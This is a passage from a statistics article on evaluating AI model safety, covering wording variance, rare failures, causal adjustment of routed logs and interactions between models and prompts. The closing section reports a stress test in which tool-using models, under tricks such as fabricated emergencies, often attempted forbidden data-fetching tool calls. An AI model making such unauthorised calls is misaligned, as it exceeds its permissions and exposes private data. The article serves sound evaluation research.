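Neither formula contains the number of responses. If the true gap is 6 points, a test with four shared wordings will detect it only about 40% of the time at the usual 5% threshold, even with unlimited responses. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 11 shared wordings, or about 55 for each model if the models don't share wordings. In practice, the evaluator needs slightly more, because the spread has to be estimated from the same wordings. With four shared wordings, a 95% interval must therefore extend 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes the margin about 11 points.

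How much sharing helps depends on how large s_p is relative to s_mp. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, ran 12 models on 10 prompts 100 times each. Every prompt asked for uses of a plastic bottle, and an automatic scorer rated the ideas for originality. The researchers also counted the ideas. The variance divided as follows:

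| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For originality, the prompt and interaction shares total about four times the interaction share alone. A comparison with separate prompts would therefore need about four times as many prompts per model as one with shared prompts, but only about 1.4 times as many when measuring the number of ideas. The prompt share for originality probably overstates the effect of wording, because some prompts gave the model a creative persona or told it to reason in steps, while others only rephrased the request or added typing errors. The experiment also used a single item and did not test safety.

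### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers developed a general method for this kind of problem, generalizability theory, to study how much a score depends on the particular questions and examiners. The analyst first decides what the scores should distinguish, here the models. Each other condition that could reasonably have been different, such as the items, wordings or runs, is called a facet. The analyst then runs a first study to estimate how much variance comes from each facet and each interaction, and uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs before running them.

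The generalizability coefficient summarises the result. It is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between the models, and it runs from 0 to 1. With k shared wordings and unlimited items and responses, it is

s_m² / (s_m² + s_mp²/k)

where s_m is the standard deviation of the models' true failure rates. If s_m and s_mp are both 5 points, the coefficient is 0.5 with one wording, 0.8 with four and 0.91 with ten. With four separate wordings per model and s_p = 10, it is only 0.44.

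In this example, adding items cannot raise a test with one wording above 0.5. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives the same kind of ceiling for tests with a single judge, since judges also add variance. Anand calculates the smallest gap that a test can distinguish from noise as 1.96 times the standard error of the gap, which is 6.9 points for four shared wordings in the example. On four sets of items scored from 0 to 5, Anand's smallest detectable gaps ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements taken from published papers was 0.28.

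Agreement between repeated runs can give a false impression of reliability. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 short texts, using four wordings of the instructions, three models as raters and five runs of each combination. Median agreement between runs was high, at 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was 0.74, because another wording or rater would often have ordered the texts differently. Running the same combination five times raised the coefficient only to 0.78, whereas using four wordings once each raised it to 0.84. Because the ratings are simulated, these figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

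### Which paraphrases count

The estimate of s_p depends on which wordings the evaluator includes in the pool. Kishore requires a paraphrase to leave the construct being measured unchanged. Instructions that add a criterion make a different test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, similarly requires all versions to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

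One of Messing's experiments shows how much this rule can matter. Messing tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with four versions of the prompt. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the prompt terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off before giving one. Messing excluded it for breaking the rule on answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%.

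In the same experiment, differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance. Most of that would not affect a comparison of models on the same questions, because a question's difficulty cancels as P(w) does. The interaction between questions and models, which does not cancel, made up 10.5%.

Messing also analysed a safety benchmark, AILuminate, and found that the wording of the prompt given to the judge contributed less than 0.5% of the variance. The experiment scored existing responses from four models and did not vary the requests that those models received, so it does not show how much the wording of requests matters in safety tests.

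Other estimates of the effect of wording are much higher. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied changes such as typing errors, extra spaces and paraphrases to common benchmarks. For most of the open models, these changes accounted for about half of the variance in whether an answer was right. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, they accounted for more than a quarter. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

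These figures are compatible with Messing's 2.7%, because the two studies split up different variances. Romanou and colleagues counted every question whose answer changed between right and wrong. Messing measured the variance of an average over 200 questions, where an answer that becomes right offsets one that becomes wrong. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so the share of variance they attribute to prompts includes run-to-run noise, and they call that share an upper limit.

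Their results are also a reason for caution about letting a language model write the paraphrases. Rewordings by GPT-4o mostly lowered scores far less than typing errors did. The researchers suggest that such rewording may standardise the language and make questions easier. A pool written this way could understate s_p for real users. In a safety test, a paraphrase can also break the rule by changing the apparent purpose of a request. "How do I get into a locked car?" and "How do I break into someone's car?" are different items, so a difference in refusals between them is not an effect of wording.

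### Noise between runs

In Larsen's study of refusals, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label between runs, depending on the model. Part of this instability came from having a third label for partial help. The average across the four models was 24.9%, but it fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

Temperature also made a large difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. This fits how variance depends on the failure rate. If a prompt produces a failure with probability q, the variance between runs is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 50% and zero when the model always or never fails.

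Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more at high temperatures. This is sensible when deciding whether a model will refuse a particular request. When comparing two models' average failure rates, though, a second response to the same prompt reduces only the noise between runs, while a response to a new item or wording also reduces other errors.

An evaluator who repeats prompts should check that the model generates a new answer each time. Anand's requests passed through a service that stored past answers, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as identical copies, which would have made the noise between runs appear to be zero.

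### Rare failures

Detecting a difference between models takes more responses when failures are rare. At failure rates of 20% and 10%, about 200 responses per model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1% and 0.5%, Kaur (2026) gives a requirement of 4,670 per model in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. By the same formula, 0.1% and 0.05% require about 47,000. One model fails half as often as the other in each case, but lower rates produce fewer failures to count in the same number of responses.

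A model that passes every prompt in a test may still fail on others. Kaur calculates that if a model has no failures in 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would produce no failures in such a test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. If two models both have no failures, both rates are probably below the limit, but the evaluator cannot tell which is lower.

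These calculations assume independent trials, but responses to the same wording are correlated. A standard correction divides the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 paraphrases with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective sample to 29% of its nominal size. Larger groups reduce it much further. With s_p = 10 points, s_mp = 5 points and an average failure rate of 15%, the correlation between responses to the same wording is also about 0.1. A thousand responses spread over four wordings then measure one model's failure rate about as precisely as 40 independent responses.

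Rare failures may also be concentrated in a few wordings. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on one wording in a hundred and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. An evaluator who draws ten wordings at random has a 90% chance of drawing none that cause failures, and would then see no failures even with a thousand responses to each wording. Ten thousand responses, each to a different wording, would almost certainly include some failures.

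The evaluator therefore has to state what counts as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful result on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, but the failure rate per response is unknown because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled. When a red-teamer adapts each message to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages.

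### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,200 responses from each of two models and has to divide them among items, wordings and repeats. The wordings here are versions of a system prompt that can go with any item. Both models receive the same combinations. The variance of the gap is

2 × [s_mi²/I + s_mp²/k + s_mip²/c + s_e²/(c × r)]

I is the number of items, k is the number of wordings, c is the number of different item-wording pairs, and r is the number of repeats of each pair. Of the new terms, s_mi covers items that affect the two models differently, s_mip covers item-wording pairs that do so, and s_e covers noise between runs. The table assumes s_mi = 15 points, s_mp = 5, s_mip = 10 and s_e = 25.

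| Items | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 40 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 12 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 1,200 | 12, one per item | 1 | 2.4 |

With one wording, increasing the number of items from 100 to 1,200 hardly helps, because the interaction between model and wording alone contributes 7.1 points of error. Replacing the 12 repeats with 12 wordings cuts the error by more than half, but using 40 wordings leaves too few items. When every item is paired with every wording and there are no repeats, the best ratio of items to wordings is s_mi²/s_mp², which is 9 to 1 here.

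The design in the last row does better because each item gets only one of the 12 wordings, assigned at random and used for both models. It needs 1,200 items, so whether it is practical may depend on how much work it takes to write them. If the evaluator instead writes separate paraphrases for each item, each paraphrase affects only that item, and the error from wording shrinks as the total number of paraphrases grows.

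Messing tested this kind of planning on the MMLU questions. A plan based on a small pilot allocated calls to new questions until they ran out, then to new wordings. Asking each question three times with one wording produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the plan's for the same number of calls.

A pilot with few wordings gives only a rough estimate of the variance between wordings. In Kishore's example, the estimate from four wordings was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases for a more stable estimate. If the estimate is still uncertain, it is safer to use too many wordings than too few. In the example above, 60 items with 20 wordings give a standard error of 3.3 points, only slightly worse than the best fully crossed design, while 300 items with 4 wordings give 3.9.

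## Adjusting for prompts that were not assigned at random

Random assignment and full crossing both require the evaluator to control which prompts each model receives. In logs of ordinary use, users, companies or routing software have already made that choice. The evaluator can sometimes correct for an uneven split of prompts afterwards, but only if the log records the features of the prompts that mattered and each model received some prompts of every kind.

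### Standardising and weighting

Suppose a log contains 1,000 responses from each model in the running example. Model A received 900 pressured and 100 plain prompts, and model B received the reverse.

| | Plain prompts | Pressured prompts | Raw failure rate | Standardised to an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 failures in 100 | 180 failures in 900 | 18.4% | 12% |
| Model B | 54 failures in 900 | 30 failures in 100 | 8.4% | 18% |

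A fails less often than B on both styles of prompt, but its raw failure rate is 10 percentage points higher. Standardisation corrects this by calculating each model's failure rate within each style and then averaging those rates with the same weights for both models. With equal weights, A's rate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12% and B's is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 30 = 18%. A's rate is now 6 points lower than B's instead of 10 points higher.

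Inverse-probability weighting gets the same answer by dividing each response's count by the probability that its prompt went to the model that answered it. Of the 1,000 pressured prompts in the log, 900 went to A, so each of A's responses to a pressured prompt counts 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times. A plain prompt had only a 0.1 probability of going to A, so each of A's responses to a plain prompt counts 10 times. A's 180 failures on pressured prompts become 200 and its 4 on plain prompts become 40, which makes 240 in a weighted total of 2,000 responses, or 12%. B's weights are the reverse, so its 30 failures on pressured prompts become 300 and its 54 on plain prompts become 60, which makes 360 in 2,000, or 18%.

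Course notes from UC Davis explain that weighting uses a model of how the treatments were assigned, while standardisation uses a model of the outcome. With one binary feature, both methods only require counting, so they give the same estimate.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The adjusted gap has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 1.5 if each model had received 500 prompts of each style. Most of the error comes from B's 100 pressured prompts, which receive half of the weight in B's adjusted rate. Analysts often measure the loss of precision by the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. A's 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of 360.

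Analysts also often cap large weights to reduce noise, but a cap can undo the correction. If each response in this log could count at most 5 times, the weighted rates would be 14.7% for A and 14.0% for B, and A would again look slightly worse.

### Regression and doubly robust estimation

A real log may record many features of each prompt. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, so a log of 2,000 responses would contain about two per combination, too few to calculate a separate failure rate for each model. Outcome regression instead fits a formula that predicts failure from the model and the features. The evaluator uses the formula to predict each model's chance of failing on every prompt in the log, including prompts that went to the other model, and then averages the predictions for each model. These averages can be wrong if the formula is wrong.

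Doubly robust estimation combines regression with weighting. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, use a standard version, which in the notation of failure rates is:

Ŷ(m, x) = r̂(m, x) + 1[M = m] × (y − r̂(m, x)) / p̂(m | x)

Here x stands for the recorded features of a prompt, M is the model that received it, and y is 1 if the response was a failure and 0 if not. The regression's prediction for model m is r̂(m, x), and p̂(m | x) is the estimated probability that such a prompt goes to model m. 1[M = m] is 1 if model m received the prompt and 0 otherwise. The formula starts with the prediction and, where model m gave the response, corrects it by the weighted prediction error. Averaging over all the prompts in the log gives the model's estimated failure rate.

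Suppose the regression ignores prompt style and predicts 18.4% for A on every prompt. That prediction is 1.6 points too low on pressured prompts and 14.4 points too high on plain ones. With the right assignment probabilities, the average correction is 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.5 × 14.4 = −6.4 points, which gives the correct rate of 12%. If the regression is right and the assignment probabilities are wrong, the prediction errors average zero within each style, so the estimate is still 12%. But if the regression ignores style and the evaluator also assumes that every prompt had an even chance of going to either model, the estimate is 18.4%, the same as the raw rate.

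The extra term can also make estimates worse. Jin and Syrgkanis tested the doubly robust correction on news summaries scored from 0 to 1. It cut the typical error from 0.048 to 0.039 for estimates based on confounded logs, but raised it from 0.084 to 0.161 for estimates based on a small randomised experiment. The experiment had no confounding to remove, so the correction mostly added noise.

### What the log has to record

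All these methods assume that, among prompts with the same recorded features, the choice of model is unrelated to how either model would respond. Tsiourvas and colleagues call this ignorability. It requires the log to record every feature that affected both the choice of model and the chance of failure. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) notes that researchers generally cannot verify such an assumption from their data, because they would need the outcomes they did not observe.

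In a hypothetical example from the same book, aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk, so those who take it die 1.5 times as often as those who do not. A doctor who relied on the raw comparison would withhold a drug that saves lives.

In the example from Frauen and colleagues, routing software produces the same pattern by sending the harder queries to the larger model, which makes that model look worse than it is. The developer wants to know E[Y(a)], the average outcome if all queries had gone to model a. To estimate it, they would compare the models on queries of similar difficulty and then average over the whole range of queries.

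The log may not record difficulty, though, and Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for the adjustment. The problem is easier if the log includes the score the router used. If that score alone determines the probability that the router chooses each model, adjusting for the score is enough, whatever went into it.

Some companies now route requests by risk, which matters more for safety comparisons than routing by difficulty. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, potentially higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 may go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The older model's log would therefore contain additional dangerous requests, which could make the model look less safe than it is. An evaluator could not reconstruct the assignment from the user's message alone,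 because the software also checks memory, files and search results. After a switch, the older model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send some conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying later that month that the company had begun testing such a system, which routed each message separately. Routing by message makes adjustment harder because the first model's replies may have contributed to the message that triggered the switch, so the earlier conversation may be both an effect of the first model and a reason for assigning the second.

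Adjustment can help a great deal when the log records enough information. Tsiourvas and colleagues took a public collection of 44,241 prompts, each answered by 13 models, and simulated a log by keeping one response per prompt, usually from a model that had done well on it. They then trained routers to choose a model for new prompts. With cost ignored, a router that did not account for the selection scored 66.9, one that fitted a separate outcome model for each language model scored 83.3, and one trained on all the responses scored 86.0. However, choosing a good model for each prompt is easier than estimating the exact gap between two models, so these scores do not show how accurate an adjusted estimate of that gap would be.

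### When a model never received a kind of prompt

The 900/100 log has overlap, since each model received at least some prompts of each style. A router that sends every request above a certain risk score to the older model removes this overlap, because the log then has no responses from the newer model to those requests. Weighting would require dividing by a probability of zero. A regression would still produce an estimate for those requests, but it would come from the assumed shape of the formula.

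Suppose a log rates the urgency of each prompt from 0 to 10. Model B received only prompts rated 0 to 4, and its failure rate rose from 2% to 6% over that range. Model A failed on 20% of prompts rated 10. A straight line through B's rates predicts that B would fail on 12% of those prompts, so B looks safer. A logistic curve, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, predicts 26%, so B looks less safe. At an urgency of 2, in the middle of B's data, the line and the curve predict 4.0% and 3.5% respectively, and it would take thousands of responses to tell which is right.

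The effective sample size does not reveal this problem. In the fully confounded design, where A received only pressured prompts, all of A's responses have equal weight. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000 out of 1,000, even though the log contains no responses from A to plain prompts.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, faced a related problem when they used one system's logged responses to estimate the quality of others. They gave a response more weight if the system being evaluated was more likely to have written it. On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, they adjusted the weights until the effective sample size rose from under 1% to over 80% of the log. The estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, about the same as chance.

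The logged responses were too unlike the ones the other systems would write. Landesberg and Narayan defined a typical range for each system that contained 90% of its own responses. For systems that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell within that range. Inaccurate probabilities probably contributed too, because even a copy of the logged system, whose weights should all have been equal, had an initial effective sample size of only 26%. Scoring fresh responses from each system ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly, and doubly robust estimation, which used both the fresh and logged responses, ranked 94.1% correctly.

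### Worst-case bounds

Without overlap, an evaluator can still calculate the range of possible gaps. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes Charles Manski's 1990 method, which keeps the observed rates and sets each missing rate to its lowest and highest possible values.

In the confounded example, A fails on 20% of pressured prompts and B on 6% of plain ones. A's rate on plain prompts and B's rate on pressured prompts are unknown, so each could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Over an equal mix of pressured and plain prompts, A's average failure rate therefore lies between 10% and 60%, and B's between 3% and 53%. A's average minus B's lies between 10 − 53 = −43 and 60 − 3 = +57 percentage points.

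This range is 100 points wide, half the 200 points possible before any test. It would have this width and include zero whatever the two observed rates were.

Narrower bounds require assumptions, and a plausible one is that pressure never lowers either model's failure rate. A's rate on plain prompts then cannot exceed 20%, so its average is at most 20%. B's rate on pressured prompts cannot be below 6%, so its average is at least 6%. The upper bound falls from +57 to +14 points, but the lower bound stays at −43, so either model could still be safer.

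*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. For this example, the report would look like this:

| Assumption about pressure, for both models | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −43 to +57 |
| It never lowers the failure rate | −43 to +14 |
| It adds between 0 and 30 points | −11 to +14 |
| It adds between 15 and 30 points | −11 to −1 |

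The upper bound of +14 is the raw gap, which is correct only if pressure has no effect on either model. The true gap is 14 minus the average effect of pressure on the two models, so A is safer if that average exceeds 14 points. The true effects in the example are 16 and 24 points, which average 20. An evaluator could look for evidence about this average in experiments that varied pressure on other models, although those results might not carry over to A and B. Each bound also has sampling error, because the observed rates are estimates.

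### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

The adjusted gap of −6 points in the 900/100 log is correct only if no difference other than prompt style mattered. It could be wrong if some requests within each style were more dangerous than others and the log did not record which. Sensitivity analysis estimates how large such a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion.

If dangerous requests raise both models' failure rates equally, the error in the adjusted gap is

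(share of dangerous requests sent to A − share sent to B) × (extra failure rate on dangerous requests)

Two equally safe models could show a gap of −6 points if A's share of dangerous requests is 20 points lower than B's and dangerous requests fail 30 points more often than other requests. A 10-point difference in shares and a 60-point difference in failure rates would produce the same gap.

The share of pressured prompts differed by 80 points between the models, and pressure raised failure rates by 20 points on average, so prompt style, which was recorded, shifted the raw gap by 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. A hidden feature with less than half that effect could account for the whole adjusted gap. An effect of that size would not be surprising if a router was sending prompts to models by risk.

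*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) devotes a chapter to another measure, the E-value, which uses ratios instead of differences. B's adjusted failure rate is 1.5 times A's, which gives an E-value of about 2.4. A hidden feature could explain the whole difference if it was 2.4 times as common among B's prompts as among A's and also multiplied the failure rate by 2.4. If one of these ratios was smaller, the other would have to be larger. Neither measure can show whether such a feature exists. Frauen and colleagues say that adapting sensitivity analysis to evaluations of language models is still largely an open problem.

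### Turning text into features

The running example reduces each prompt to one of two styles. Real prompts also differ in topic, tone, length, language and apparent purpose, and any of these might affect both the choice of model and the chance of failure.

A common approach is to convert the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places similar texts close together. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to compare prompt templates, because a template tried mostly on easy queries looks better than it is. Its method, double machine learning, predicts both the outcome and the choice of template from the query, then tests how the parts that the query did not predict are related. Its estimates ranked templates on new queries more accurately than an ordinary predictive model did. The paper's system for finding better prompts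 performed worse when ordinary predictions replaced the causal estimates, especially on hard queries.

This is evidence that adjusting for an embedding is better than not adjusting, but an embedding can still omit the feature that matters. Jin and Syrgkanis show that how much a summary captures depends on the outcome being measured. They summarised proposed software fixes using simple statistics about each change. These statistics explained 35% of the variance in a score based on qualities such as size and focus, but 8% when the score depended mainly on whether the fix worked. Similarly, an embedding that captures the topic of a request well may not distinguish a nurse asking about overdoses from someone planning one.

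Recording more detail makes it more plausible that the log includes everything that matters, but it also weakens overlap. With enough detail, almost every prompt is unique, and only one model received it. A system prompt that names the model or the company's product would identify the model exactly. The evaluator has to leave out such details and assume that they do not affect failures.

### Consequences of the model

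An evaluator might also want to adjust for features of the responses, such as their length or whether the model refused. This is a mistake when the aim is to estimate the model's whole effect, because the model produced those features. Suppose A and B each receive the same 1,000 harmful requests:

| | Refusals | Failures | Failure rate | Failure rate when the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
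| Model A | 900 | 80 | 8% | 80% |
| Model B | 500 | 250 | 25% | 50% |

Comparing only the responses without a refusal makes A look less safe, even though it fails about a third as often overall. A avoids failures mainly by refusing, so this adjustment removes most of what makes it safer. The remaining requests also differ between the models, since A answered only 100 and those may have been the most cleverly disguised.

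Adjusting for response length has the same problem. A model that gives short answers may fail less often because it leaves out dangerous details, and comparing responses of equal length would hide that advantage. In the causal diagram that Jin and Syrgkanis use, the model affects the outcome only through its output. An analysis that held the whole output fixed would therefore find no difference between any two models.

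Evaluators should adjust only for factors that were fixed before the model responded. In a conversation, that excludes the user's later messages. Even the first prompt can depend on the model if somebody wrote it to suit that model.

### The case for using logs

Logs record what people really ask and how often, including questions no evaluator would have thought to test. They also grow without extra experiments. Tsiourvas and colleagues argue that sending every query to every model is too expensive and that new releases quickly make the resulting data out of date. Large logs are especially useful for studying rare failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 responses, a log of ten million would contain about 100 failures, while an experiment with 10,000 responses would have a 90% chance of finding none.

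But an evaluator who has the logged prompts can collect new responses instead of relying on the logged ones. For single questions, the evaluator can draw a random sample of prompts from the log and send each one to every model, which gives a fully crossed design with realistic prompts. Whatever led a user to choose one model has no effect on how the models respond to the same text in a fresh session.

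Replaying prompts is not enough when the outcome is a user's rating, because people who prefer a model's style may both choose it and rate it more generously. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, replay plus a small randomised experiment is enough to estimate how well each model would do. Replay shows what each model would write, and the experiment shows how users would rate it. The log then only makes the estimates more precise.

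In their summarisation test, logs helped mainly when the experiment was very small. They measured regret, the average loss from recommending a model other than the best one for each article. With 20 experimental ratings and 2,000 logged ones, regret was 0.0128 for the best method that used the log and 0.0170 for the method that ignored it. With 200 experimental ratings, the method that ignored the log did slightly better, with a regret of 0.0121. The difference at 20 ratings is partly noise, because the regret of the method that ignored the log fell to 0.0140 in a run with a larger log, which could not have affected it.

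The proof covers only single responses, and an evaluator cannot replay a long conversation with another model beyond the first reply. An agent's actions on outside systems are also hard to replay, because those systems may have changed. Providers retire old models, and privacy rules may prevent an evaluator from sending a user's text to another company. In these cases, an adjusted comparison of logs may be the only evidence available.

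A company that controls the router can make its future logs more useful by sending a small random share of ordinary queries to each model and recording the assignment probabilities. Doing the same with dangerous requests would defeat the purpose of routing them to a model with less capacity for harm. The company could instead replay those requests internally, without showing anyone the responses.

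## When the same wording moves models differently

In the running example, random assignment, full crossing and adjustment all give the same average gap between models A and B, −6 percentage points over an equal mix of plain and pressured prompts. But A fails 2 points less often than B on plain prompts and 10 points less often on pressured ones, because pressure raises B's failure rate more than A's. This is an interaction, and some interactions are large enough to change which model looks safer.

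### The size of an interaction depends on the scale

Pressure raises A's failure rate from 4% to 20% and B's from 6% to 30%. In points, the interaction is 16 − 24 = −8. There are other ways to compare the two increases:

| Effect of pressure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points added to the failure rate | 16 | 24 |
| Failure rate multiplied by | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Odds of failure multiplied by | 6.0 | 6.7 |
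| Safe rate multiplied by | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Pressure multiplies both failure rates by exactly five, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. There is a slight one on the odds scale, where a failure rate of 20% becomes 20 to 80, or 0.25. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a formula for each of these three scales, and the same four rates can show an interaction on one scale and none on another.

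The choice of scale can decide a study's result. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, re-examined a trial of ultrasound for infants with suspected hip problems. Ultrasound cut the share of infants treated from 97% to 68% where doctors strongly suspected a problem, and from 32% to 28% where they moderately suspected one. The two effects differed significantly when measured in percentage points or odds (p < 0.001), but not when measured as ratios (p = 0.14). White and Elbourne show that the scale matters most when the groups start from very different rates, and they advise investigators to choose, before the analysis, the scale on which they expect the effects to be most alike.

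The right scale depends on the evaluator's question. Over 10,000 requests, pressure adds about 1,600 failures with A and 2,400 with B, so percentage points are more useful to anyone who has to deal with those failures. Predicting the effect on a new model is a separate question, and the two scales can give very different predictions. If model C fails on 1% of plain prompts, multiplying by five predicts 5% under pressure, while adding the average 20 points predicts 21%.

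### Changed gaps and reversed rankings

Model A fails less often than B on both styles, so the interaction changes the size of the gap but not its direction. No change of scale can alter that order, because a higher failure rate always means higher odds. But when the running example also included the wording that presents a request as a story, A failed on 36% of requests with that wording and B on 27%, which reversed the ranking. Medical statisticians call this a qualitative interaction, which *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* defines as one treatment being better for some patients and the alternative better for the rest. White and Elbourne note that a change of scale can usually remove an interaction that only alters the size of an effect, but never a qualitative one.

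Changing the prompt can reverse the ranking of even two versions of the same model. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared the small open model Qwen2.5-7B at 8-bit and 4-bit precision. Each version was given order-management tasks under five different prompts and had to finish them after one of its tools failed temporarily. On tasks that both versions could do without the fault, the 8-bit version's recovery rate was 50 percentage points lower than the 4-bit version's under one prompt and 35 points higher under another. Each figure is based on only ten tasks, but the 95% intervals (−65 to −35 and +20 to +50) are far apart.

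The average over the five prompts is −4 points on those shared tasks. It is +2.5 if the evaluator counts all 20 tasks and scores a task as failed when a version could not do it even without the fault. Neither average would help someone choose a version for a particular prompt. Hu's test measures reliability rather than safety, and the five prompts differ in more than phrasing, since only one explicitly requires repeated attempts before giving up on a tool.

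### Splitting the gap of 14 points

In the lopsided test, A failed on 20% of pressured prompts and B on 6% of plain ones. Suppose the evaluator has since measured the two missing cells and wants to say how much of the 14-point gap is due to the model. One way is to start from B on plain prompts and change one thing at a time:

| Order of changes | Part due to the model | Part due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
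| Model, then prompt | 6% to 4%: −2 | 4% to 20%: +16 |
| Prompt, then model | 30% to 20%: −10 | 6% to 30%: +24 |
| Average of the two orders | −6 | +20 |

Both orders are correct, and which one is useful depends on the prompts a team uses. A team switching from B to A should expect its failure rate to fall by 2 points if it uses plain prompts and by 10 points if it uses pressured prompts. All four rates are known here, so more data would not help choose between the two orders.

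The average is called the Shapley value, a term from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint result among players. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could change. Two factors can change in two orders, and three factors, such as the model, the prompt and the judge, can change in six. With three factors, the evaluator needs the failure rates of all eight combinations.

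Demographers have had an equivalent method since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two groups' rates, such as their death rates. One part comes from the groups' composition and the other from their rates within each category. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formulas, which apply directly to models A and B. The model's part weights the gap on each style by the average share of that style in the two models' tests. All of B's prompts were plain and none of A's were, so each style has an average share of one half:

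0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−10) = −6

The prompt's part multiplies the difference in shares by the two models' average failure rate on each style, which is 25% for pressured prompts and 5% for plain ones:

25 × (1 − 0) + 5 × (0 − 1) = +20

Kitagawa also proposed a version with a separate interaction term. With B on plain prompts as the reference, the 14 points divide into −2 for the model, +24 for the prompt and −8 for the interaction. With A on pressured prompts as the reference, they divide into −10, +16 and +8, so the choice of reference changes even the sign of the interaction term.

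Averaging the two orders assumes that the gap on plain prompts and the gap on pressured prompts matter equally, which nothing in the data supports. If nine requests in ten are plain, an evaluator could reasonably weight the orders nine to one, which gives −2.8 points for the model and +16.8 for the prompt. The split also assumes that percentage points are the right scale. A's 20% is 3.33 times B's 6%, and this ratio is the product of 2/3 for the model and 5 for the prompt. These factors are the same in either order because the two effects don't interact on the ratio scale. The gap can be divided between model and prompt in a single way only when their effects don't interact on the chosen scale.

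### Six models under three system prompts

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured such interactions in models that can make tool calls, which are instructions to outside software such as a database. Six models acted as assistants in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, law and finance, with mock tools that returned invented private data. Each field had seven scenarios designed to get the model to fetch data it should not. Some used a trick, such as a fabricated emergency, and others were direct requests.

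The researchers tested every model on every scenario under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use the available tools to help. The safety prompt added an instruction to check that each action was authorised, and the tool-encouraging prompt told the model to call tools proactively. The researchers collected 13,533 responses to these scenarios in February 2026, about 750 per cell. Under fixed rules, a response counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden call.

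| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging | Range in points | Range in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 | 6.7-fold |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 | 14.2-fold |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 | 4.2-fold |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 | 3.8-fold |
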